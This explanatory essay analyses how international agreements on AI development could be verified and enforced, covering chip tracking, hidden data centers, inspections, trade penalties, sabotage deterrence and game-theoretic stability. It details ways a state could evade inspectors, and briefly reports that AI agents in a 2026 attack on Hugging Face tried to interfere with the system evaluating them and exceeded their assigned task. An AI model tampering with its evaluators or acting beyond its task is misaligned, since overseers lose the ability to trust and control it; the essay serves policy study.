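The United States imposed its export controls on China, a rival that never agreed to them. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have to hide only from foreign authorities. If China had joined an agreement, its own police could close the gray market, as they closed factories making CFC-11, and restricting the supply of chips might work better than it has so far. But a government that had decided to cheat would protect its smugglers, and the American experience would be a fairly good guide to how well the restrictions would work.

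China can't end the American export controls by meeting published conditions, so it has a strong reason to develop substitutes. A treaty could instead promise chips to states that comply and withhold them only from violators, which would give members less reason to build their own supply. That promise would have to outlast changes of government in the supplier countries, but American policy on the H20 chip changed twice within four months.

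Denial would also take effect slowly, since it blocks new chips while a violator can keep using its existing chips for years. It would be a much weaker threat against the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts a large share of those already in use. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle withhold manufacturing, machines and memory from American companies, but all three rely on the United States for their defense, the Netherlands through NATO.

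## Checking an AI agreement when a state is trying to deceive

A government that signed a cap on AI training and then cheated would be a harder opponent than a chip smuggler, because it controls its own police, customs records and power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that such a government would spend billions of dollars on its secret project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The report's goal for verification is to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

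Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centers do only what their owners report, and that nobody is hiding a large group of chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. The three technical layers also require somebody to count the chips and enter the buildings.

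### How small a hidden cluster could be

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would also monitor every group of more than 16 H100 chips, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a cheat gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, 16 chips perform

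16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

and take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming 50 percent use and faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent, a thousand chips would take 29 days and draw one to two megawatts, about as much as 1,000 to 2,000 American homes. Inspectors would therefore need to find clusters of around 1,000 chips, and some smaller ones, since 250 chips could finish in four months.

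As algorithms improve, a state needs less compute to reach a given capability, so inspectors have to detect smaller training runs each year. Both MIRI reports use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three annually. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years since the start | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Time on 16 chips | Chips for a 29-day run | Power for that run |
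|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 1,000 | 1–2 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 330 | 330–670 kW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 110 | 110–220 kW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 37 | 37–74 kW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks | 12 | 12–25 kW |

Before the end of the fourth year, a month-long run would fit on the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. A cheating state that still had 1,000 chips could go far past the original limit, because a month of training on them would achieve about 80 times as much as at the start. Progress could also be faster than the table assumes, since Scher and Thiergart expected automated AI research to speed it up.

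For this reason the draft would also ban research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban, some aimed at covert projects. But a few researchers with ordinary computers leave much less evidence than a data center.

A higher cap would be easier to enforce. Some proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take about a million H100s running for a month, and no state could easily hide that many. But a higher cap would also let everyone legally train much more powerful models.

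### Searching for hidden data centers

Satellites can find the largest data centers without any government's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this becomes harder as clusters shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

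Electricity records have a similar limit. AI chips draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could not pick out a 100-kilowatt load among those of millions of ordinary business customers. They would also need the cooperation of local utilities, which a cheating government could instruct to falsify the records.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a submerged center with 100,000 chips is technically feasible but would require a demanding operation at sea. Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier.

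A state could also split one training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, and think a determined government would accept a cost increase of 30 percent. They therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves and searching for buildings only as a supplement. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but the calculation above requires finding 1,000 chips, a tenth of the number satellites can reliably detect.

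### Counting chips and entering data centers

Chip accounting compares the number of chips factories have made with the number each country declares, to show how many are missing. It needs sales records, a register of serial numbers, and monitoring at the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, parties would declare their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and Thiergart think such a register could be ready within a year.

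Chips made before the agreement are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand clusters of the size in the example. A state could also declare too few chips from the start, as Syria did with its chemical weapons, and falsify the records of its own chip factories. Location checks would help only with chips that have the feature and whose owners don't disable it.

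Inspectors in a data center can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone moves or modifies the machines. Inspections could begin within a year if governments allowed them. But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, and inspectors would see only the declared sites.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check states that were trying to deceive them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that their early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite these inspections. The strongest later system has no known major failure, partly because intelligence agencies tell the inspectors where to look. That record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations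 under that system, and any undetected violations are missing from the record.

The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, but its voting rules could make them useless against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An executive council, at first made up of only those two, must approve these inspections, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. Unless inspections are exempt from that rule, either government could veto a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, doesn't let any single state veto a challenge inspection.

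### Checking what the chips are doing

A state could also hide a forbidden training run among the legitimate work of a declared data center. Power meters and other external sensors show how heavily the chips are being used. Inspectors compare the readings with the jobs the operator has declared and look for unexplained computing time. Small errors matter because, in a data center with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of unexplained computing is equivalent to 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP every month. An operator could also disguise training as ordinary use by running it less efficiently, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily tolerate a 20 percent slowdown.

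Network taps copy the data that chips send one another, so inspectors can check whether it fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues say engineers could add taps to existing machines, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. A simpler approach is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' written questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run requires. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon, because it works with existing technology and inspectors never see the code. But it would interfere with permitted uses such as generating video, and it would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication.

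Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of declared jobs. If they check n jobs of equal size and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/n of all the jobs are false. With 300 clean checks, that limit is 1 percent, or the equivalent of 1,000 chips in the data center above. With 3,000, it falls to 100 chips, which would need almost ten months for the same run. The method works only if the operator must commit to a record before learning which jobs inspectors will choose, and if re-running a job would expose a false record.

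Security features inside the chips could allow the most accurate checks, because the chips would log their own activity. But each side would have to trust the design, and American companies design most of the chips. A government that owns the chips could also take them apart and try to defeat the security. Scher and colleagues expect suitable features to take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since researchers made that estimate in 2024. A separate security processor, sealed in a case with each existing chip, might be ready in one to two years, with another year needed for production and installation.

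In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances. In the meantime, the MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Inspectors can easily check that a data center is idle, but the shutdown would do serious economic harm to a country whose businesses depend on AI.

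### Witnesses and spies

People can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a hidden site or the purpose of a project. Whistleblowers need secure ways to report and a promise of asylum, and interviews need a neutral place where witnesses feel safe. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower and interview programs could both be ready within a year. The programs fail when participants are loyal, frightened or good at lying. The MIRI draft would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. A compliant country might reasonably want this oversight, but a cheating one could use it to keep witnesses quiet.

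Larger projects should be more likely to leak. If each participant had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a project with 500 people would leak 99 percent of the time and one with 20 people only 18 percent of the time. But the Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, and Western leaders learned its scale only from a defector. Secrecy and fear evidently kept each person's chance of reporting it far below 1 percent. An AI project could be much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. The small number also helps inspectors, who could keep track of where many of those people work.

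Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, intercept messages and study satellite images without the target's cooperation. The draft would bar parties from interfering with these national technical means or deliberately hiding from them. But other governments can't easily check the findings, because publishing the evidence may reveal how an agency obtained it. Countries without large intelligence services would have to decide whether to believe the United States or China.

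### Why states might refuse inspections

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that the difficulty of monitoring is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If the rival needs more access to be reassured than the state can safely give, they won't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

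AI makes the problem worse in some respects. Access that would expose a forbidden training run might also expose the model's weights, which someone could steal just by copying them. The same data centers may also serve armies and spy agencies. An article in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity, whereas an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

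Even the addresses of AI chips are sensitive. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, because they would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. That country could see the register as a list of targets, much as Iran has reason to fear an inventory of its uranium. Baker replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both also had missile submarines that were hard to find, so an attack on the listed bases would not have disarmed them. A country that moved nearly all its AI chips into declared buildings would have few left if those buildings were attacked.

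Harack and colleagues would protect secrets by having computers examine the sensitive material and report only the result. Monitoring devices in each data center would record evidence of the work done there. When inspectors chose a job to check, the operator would send the code, data and model weights to a separate data center that both governments had examined. Computers there would repeat the job and disclose only whether it matched the record, so nobody from the rival government would see the model.

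But both governments would have to trust that this shared data center could not leak secrets and that the other side had not rigged it. Scher and Thiergart think building that trust might take years of joint work. Hidden flaws in hardware are difficult to find, and commercial chips have not been tested enough against attacks by the most capable states. Limiting the connections between chips avoids much of this problem because inspectors don't need to see the code, but it can't show what a model has learned to do.

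Another compromise in the MIRI draft is to give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Defense ministries might accept those terms, but they would also know where to put a forbidden project, so the automatic checks would have to be strongest at military sites.

### What earlier treaties suggest

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University, looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 5 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. Under one two-country treaty, 30 American inspectors lived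 beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, appeared in treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a broad AI treaty should include similar protections. They recommend a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people to investigate anomalies. Its findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated than one government's accusations.

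The data record what negotiators agreed to, so they are weaker evidence about what catches cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Chemical weapons inspectors look for substances with few or no peaceful uses, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The existing agencies pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, but a leading AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

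One useful proposal is to have unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. A challenge inspection requires a government to accuse another state, which it may be unwilling to do if that state has a powerful patron.

False alarms would be common. Suppose monitors watch 3,000 sites, one of which is cheating, and each month they have a 90 percent chance of flagging the cheating site and a 1 percent chance of flagging each honest one. They would produce about 30 false alarms a month, and only 3 percent of alarms would be genuine. An inspectorate could handle that workload, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Inspections would also carry little stigma if most found nothing. But a cheating state could dismiss a real alarm as another error, set off alarms deliberately to wear out the inspectors, or keep its activity just below the level that triggers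 an alarm. Adding some random inspections would make the last tactic riskier.

### False accusations and forged evidence

A spoiler could attack the inspections as well as evade them. It might accuse a compliant rival of hiding a cluster, forge satellite images or documents, send a false defector, or claim that the inspectors are spies. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of verification. Finding one hidden cluster proves a violation, but no search can prove that none exists. If inspectors visit the building and find nothing, the accuser can say that somebody moved the chips. Russia kept its claims about Ukrainian laboratories on official agendas for months without proving them. A similar unresolved accusation about AI would give the accuser an excuse to abandon its own limits.

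Evidence from several independent sources is the best protection against forgery, because a state making a false accusation would need power records, shipping documents, satellite images and witnesses that all agreed to be convincing. But the sources have to be independent in practice. If three methods each miss a hidden cluster 40 percent of the time, all three will miss it about 6 percent of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 40 percent of the time if they all depend on the same falsified register of chips. Images from three satellites are also little help if one ally's intelligence agency selected them all.

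Sharing raw data lets other governments check the analysis themselves. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Parties to an AI agreement could share power readings in the same way, but sharing network data might expose their models. They could instead exchange a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and open the full record to trusted examiners only in a dispute. The hashes would reveal later changes to the records, but not whether somebody had rigged the meter beforehand.

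The parties need to agree on rules of evidence before the first accusation. The rules would set the standard of proof, the deadlines and the information an accuser must submit, so that nobody could raise the standard after seeing the findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would have mattered in Syria. The rules would have to distinguish such a refusal from a legitimate dispute over secrets, or states could use false accusations to force rivals to open their laboratories. They would also need frequent revision as the technology changed, and each revision would give an obstructive state another chance to delay.

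Approving findings by majority vote prevents the accused state or its patron from blocking them, as OPCW members showed when they voted to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Either can still reject the findings, as Russia did with the detailed report on Douma, and a powerful state could threaten voters, as the United States did over shipping emissions. Majority voting wouldn't work at first under the MIRI draft, because its council would have only two members and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft could instead let inspectors publish their findings and evidence without a vote, and have governments vote only on the response.

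## Incentives and penalties in proposed AI agreements

In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection deters a violator only if the violator expects to lose by being caught, and that other governments often fail to respond. Their evidence may be ambiguous, leaders who championed the treaty may not want to admit that it has failed, and voters may not want to pay for rearmament. North Korea later kept its plutonium even though inspectors had proved its declaration false.

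Several proposals for AI agreements specify in advance how to respond to countries that cheat or stay out. Some would deny those countries chips or trade, some would threaten sabotage, and some would let the other side catch up quickly. A penalty that deters a small country may not deter the United States or China.

### The MIRI draft's terms for outsiders and defectors

The MIRI draft treaty would let members use AI chips under supervision and try to keep the chips from everyone else. Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to cover the whole world eventually. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

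Article IV caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. An Indian company would therefore need American and Chinese permission even for a run within the treaty's limits, which gives India a reason not to join.

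Countries that stayed out, however, would face trade restrictions. Under Article VI, members would refuse outsiders AI chips and chip-making equipment in nearly all cases. They would also need authorization to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. Members could trade AI chips among themselves fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve sales of chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

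The main reward for joining is in Article VII, which lets members keep running their AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden work. Outsiders could still rent time on those supervised chips unless members banned this. Renting would weaken the incentive to join because it would give outsiders some of the benefits of membership without inspections at home.

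Article VIII forbids members to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. A company couldn't avoid the rules by hiring a researcher in one country to operate chips in another.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. The terms might keep a small country that depends on imported chips from leaving. But a US government that believed its supreme interests required it to leave would be very unlikely to spend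 a year dismantling its data centers under Chinese supervision.

Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or seek to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

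A spoiler could exploit a weakness in these safeguards. The draft treats any unauthorized project over its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could qualify. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model. A response must still be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state judges this first and the executive council reviews it afterward. Because the council needs consensus between the United States and China, either could apparently bomb a third country's data center on doubtful evidence and then block any finding against itself.

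Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. It proposes a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could veto a search of its own territory. This rule is better for catching a powerful country that cheats, but it makes those two countries less likely to sign.

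### How outsiders could weaken the agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, has listed ways in which non-parties could undermine it. Most obviously, they could build superintelligence. They could also develop better chips and algorithms, which would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. Researchers might move to non-parties, and members might secretly send forbidden work there. Companies in non-party states could undercut firms that pay for compliance, and those firms would then lobby their own governments not to join. Even a harmless non-party has to be monitored, which adds to the members' costs when the coalition is small.

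Few items on this list require the outsider to want the agreement to fail. Most describe ordinary business by a holdout that might join on better terms. The team would offer poorer countries technical help and a share of the coalition's computing power, and the founders would pay for most of the early monitoring. It would also ban imports of AI services from outsiders and find safer jobs for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a rogue project to hire. The team expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.

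The most dangerous case on the list is a country that believes it can finish its AI project before anyone stops it. Denying it chips does little if it already has them. If other governments weren't sure that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race as well.

### Trade penalties and the size of coalitions

The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 why many agreements stay small without penalties like the ozone treaty's trade ban. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

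In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 5, and each country's cut is worth 2 to every country. If all of them cut, each gains 195. If only two cut, both lose, because each pays 5 for benefits worth 4. Three countries would gain 1 each, and none would leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it receives 6 without paying anything and would gain only 3 as a member, so the agreement stops at three members.

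In this example, large coalitions form only when there is little to gain. If each cut were worth 0.06 to every country, a coalition would need 84 members for cutting to be worthwhile, but each country would gain only 1 even if all of them cooperated.

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to change this result. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club lasted. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left many outside.

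A small tariff works in the simulation because the carbon price is also small. For a country whose exports to the club equal 10 percent of its economy, a 3 percent tariff would cost about 0.3 percent of national income if its exporters absorbed all of it. A government that expected advanced AI to add several percent to its economy or win it a war would willingly pay that. Denying chips is a stronger penalty because it also makes the forbidden project harder. Countries can also use trade threats against an agreement, as the United States did to stop the shipping charge.

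Barrett's result applies only partly to AI. His model assumes that each country's restraint helps regardless of what others do, which is roughly true of limiting cyberattacks or the spread of dangerous models. The assumption fails if one reckless project could kill everyone, as MIRI believes. Restraint would then be useful only if every country capable of such a project accepted it, and free riding would make little sense for a government that believed in the danger. Few countries are capable of such a project today, so even a small coalition could include most of the world's AI chips. Governments' disagreement about how great the danger is and how soon it could arrive is a harder problem.

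### Warning signs and unknown thresholds

In experiments published in 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Groups of ten people could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster that would cost all of them. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much they had to raise, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do mattered much less.

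Uncertainty about how much is needed to prevent a disaster can make cheating pay. Suppose a disaster would cost each player €15, and a group has raised exactly the 150 units needed to prevent it. A player who holds back one unit saves €1 but loses €15. If the required amount could instead be anything from 100 to 200 with equal probability, holding back one unit raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This costs the player an expected 15 cents, less than the €1 saved. It costs the group as a whole an expected €1.50, but no single player bears all of that loss.

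AI resembles the version of the experiments in which the amount was unknown. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and their cap of 10^24 FLOP is a cautious guess. Each government could tell itself that a run of 2 × 10^24 would probably do no harm. The experiments suggest that fear of disaster won't be enough to enforce a cap, so the parties would have to attach a definite penalty to crossing it. They don't prove that an AI agreement would fail, because they involved small sums and equal players who couldn't punish one another.

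In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries should negotiate when to slow or pause AI development rather than how fast it should advance. They would make the danger less vague by agreeing in advance on warning signs, which could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, models trying to manipulate their evaluations, and sudden increases in computing power. Specified kinds of development would slow or pause when the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

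Some of these warning signs are vague. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A pact in force at the time would have needed a rule for whether one such incident was enough to stop work, and whether work should stop at one company or everywhere. In later experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found that reducing uncertainty restored cooperation only once the remaining range was quite narrow. Warning signs would therefore need numerical thresholds, such as a share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, and someone other than the developer would have to take the measurements.

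Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance is the better choice. The proposal draws on Wagman's work against money laundering, which included chairing the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force. The task force, which has no treaty or police, reviews countries' financial controls and publishes a "grey list" and a "black list" of those with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat transactions with the listed countries more cautiously. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

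An AI version of the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist could name countries that don't supervise their data centers, making chip suppliers, cloud companies and insurers wary of them. Companies would impose much of the penalty without waiting for governments to vote on sanctions. This could work well against a country that wanted to rent computing power to developers avoiding the rules. But the task force decides by consensus, and it has been gentler with powerful members. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist the country over the next two years despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

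### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent for great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centers. Each state would hold back because it expected its own project to fail. The three thought something like this already existed, because no major power would let another gain such an advantage if it could prevent this.

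The threat of sabotage needs no treaty or inspectors, and a spoiler can't veto it. But a state has to carry out the sabotage before its rival succeeds, relying on an estimate of how close the rival is, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Critics, including analysts at the American think tank RAND, objected that no clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and that an attack might only delay a project.

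In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 1987 treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can measure how close a training run is to superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

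Sabotage could also start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against dangerous programs, and that written rules make the threat clearer and the attacks more limited. They treat military action as a last resort. Clear rules could prevent some misunderstandings, but they wouldn't make a nuclear-armed country accept the bombing of its data centers. A promise not to retaliate would be least reliable when an attack had just killed people. The strikes on Iran also left its enriched uranium unaccounted for, and a model's weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

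The threat of sabotage is more credible against a country that has a few large data centers and no nuclear weapons, although chip denial and sanctions would also work best against such a country. The United States and China might instead respond to fear of sabotage by each other by burying, scattering or hiding their computing power, which would make inspections harder.

### Why being able to resume quickly may help

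A less violent response to a cheating superpower is to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines when the threat of doing so would be enough to deter cheating. The report is about processors attached to AI chips that could prove what the chips had done or block forbidden work.

In their model, two rivals get 1 each if both keep the agreement. If one cheats, the other finds out and a race begins. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in a disaster for both, and q the chance that the side that cheats first wins if there is no disaster. Losing is worth 0, the same as a disaster. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

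W(1 − d)q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as cheating first gives no more than a 74 percent chance of winning. The table shows this limit for other values.

| Value of winning (W) | 10% chance of disaster | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | Cheating never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 56% |

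An even race gives each side a 50 percent chance of winning. With W = 3 and a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster, a state would cheat even if it gained no head start, so inspections could not preserve the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing with one in which chips block forbidden work. The reporting agreement is more stable, although it seems weaker, because a country that discovers cheating can resume its own work at once. Under the blocking agreement, a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Suppose the first cheat's chance of winning is 55 percent when the rival can respond at once and 80 percent when it can't. With W = 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of disaster, cheating is worth 0.74 under the reporting agreement and 1.08 under the blocking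 agreement.

The argument fails if one side could cheat and do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive lead before the other noticed and responded. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered this implausible if monitoring was nearly immediate, because the cheating side would have to succeed within hours. But monitoring that fast doesn't exist yet, and a project in an undeclared building might run for months. Being able to resume development also has a drawback, because both sides would start the new race with large amounts of unused computing power. Chips that block forbidden work would slow that race.

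The model also treats defeat as equal to disaster, which makes the agreement look somewhat too stable. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 74 percent to about 68 percent. A state that is already far ahead may be above the limit before it cheats. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could then offer it concessions to make staying in the agreement more valuable.

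A threat to quickly resume development works between two governments that both fear a race, but it wouldn't deter a spoiler that wants the race to restart. Against smaller states, members would do better to keep chips scarce, so that a cheating state would need years to build up its computing power and others would have time to intervene.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could also build their promises into the AI systems they use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that obey their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent running a military network might refuse to attack another country's power grid. Governments could then rely less on intrusive monitoring of how their rivals used AI. The article also considers longer-term promises, such as sharing the economic benefits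 of AI, which a leading country might otherwise abandon once it no longer needed its partners.

Treaty-following agents would need to interpret legal language reliably and resist orders to look for loopholes. *Treaty-Following AI* treats both as open problems and does not cover agents deployed by private companies. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that went beyond their assigned task, so developers can't yet count on agents to respect even simpler limits.

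A government that wanted to cheat could keep a second set of agents that weren't required to follow the treaty. Its rivals would have to confirm which model was running on its computers, which would pose much the same problem for inspectors as finding a hidden training run. Treaty-following agents would be more useful for preventing violations that a government didn't intend, or that one ministry tried to order without the others knowing.

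### Whether a treaty would bind only the honest

Some critics think none of these designs can solve the basic problem. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake and that AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations." They argue that if the United States limited its own industry, its rivals would catch up or pull ahead. They also doubt that any country would give foreign inspectors the access to models, data and code needed to check compliance.

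The Soviet biological weapons program supports McBride and Thierer's distrust of illiberal governments, since Moscow began expanding it soon after signing the ban. But they are wrong to treat cheating as a habit of illiberal governments alone. The United States abandoned the Iran deal while Iran was keeping to it. Their argument is strongest against agreements without verification. Wagman starts from the same distrust and concludes that each side should limit itself only if it has enough confidence that the other is doing so too. McBride and Thierer argue that this confidence is unattainable. They may be right about inspecting the inner workings of models, but counting chips and limiting the connections between them require much less access.

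Their alternative is for the United States to stay ahead, which is sensible if the main danger is a Chinese victory but offers no protection if the winner could lose control of what it builds. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, they assume that W is high and d is close to zero, and no agreement would be stable with those values.

Another objection is that many proposals rely on a national regulator that can shut down a company against the government's wishes, and China has no regulators with that independence. Local officials may also protect businesses that bring growth. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government with a prized AI company would have the same incentive to protect it.

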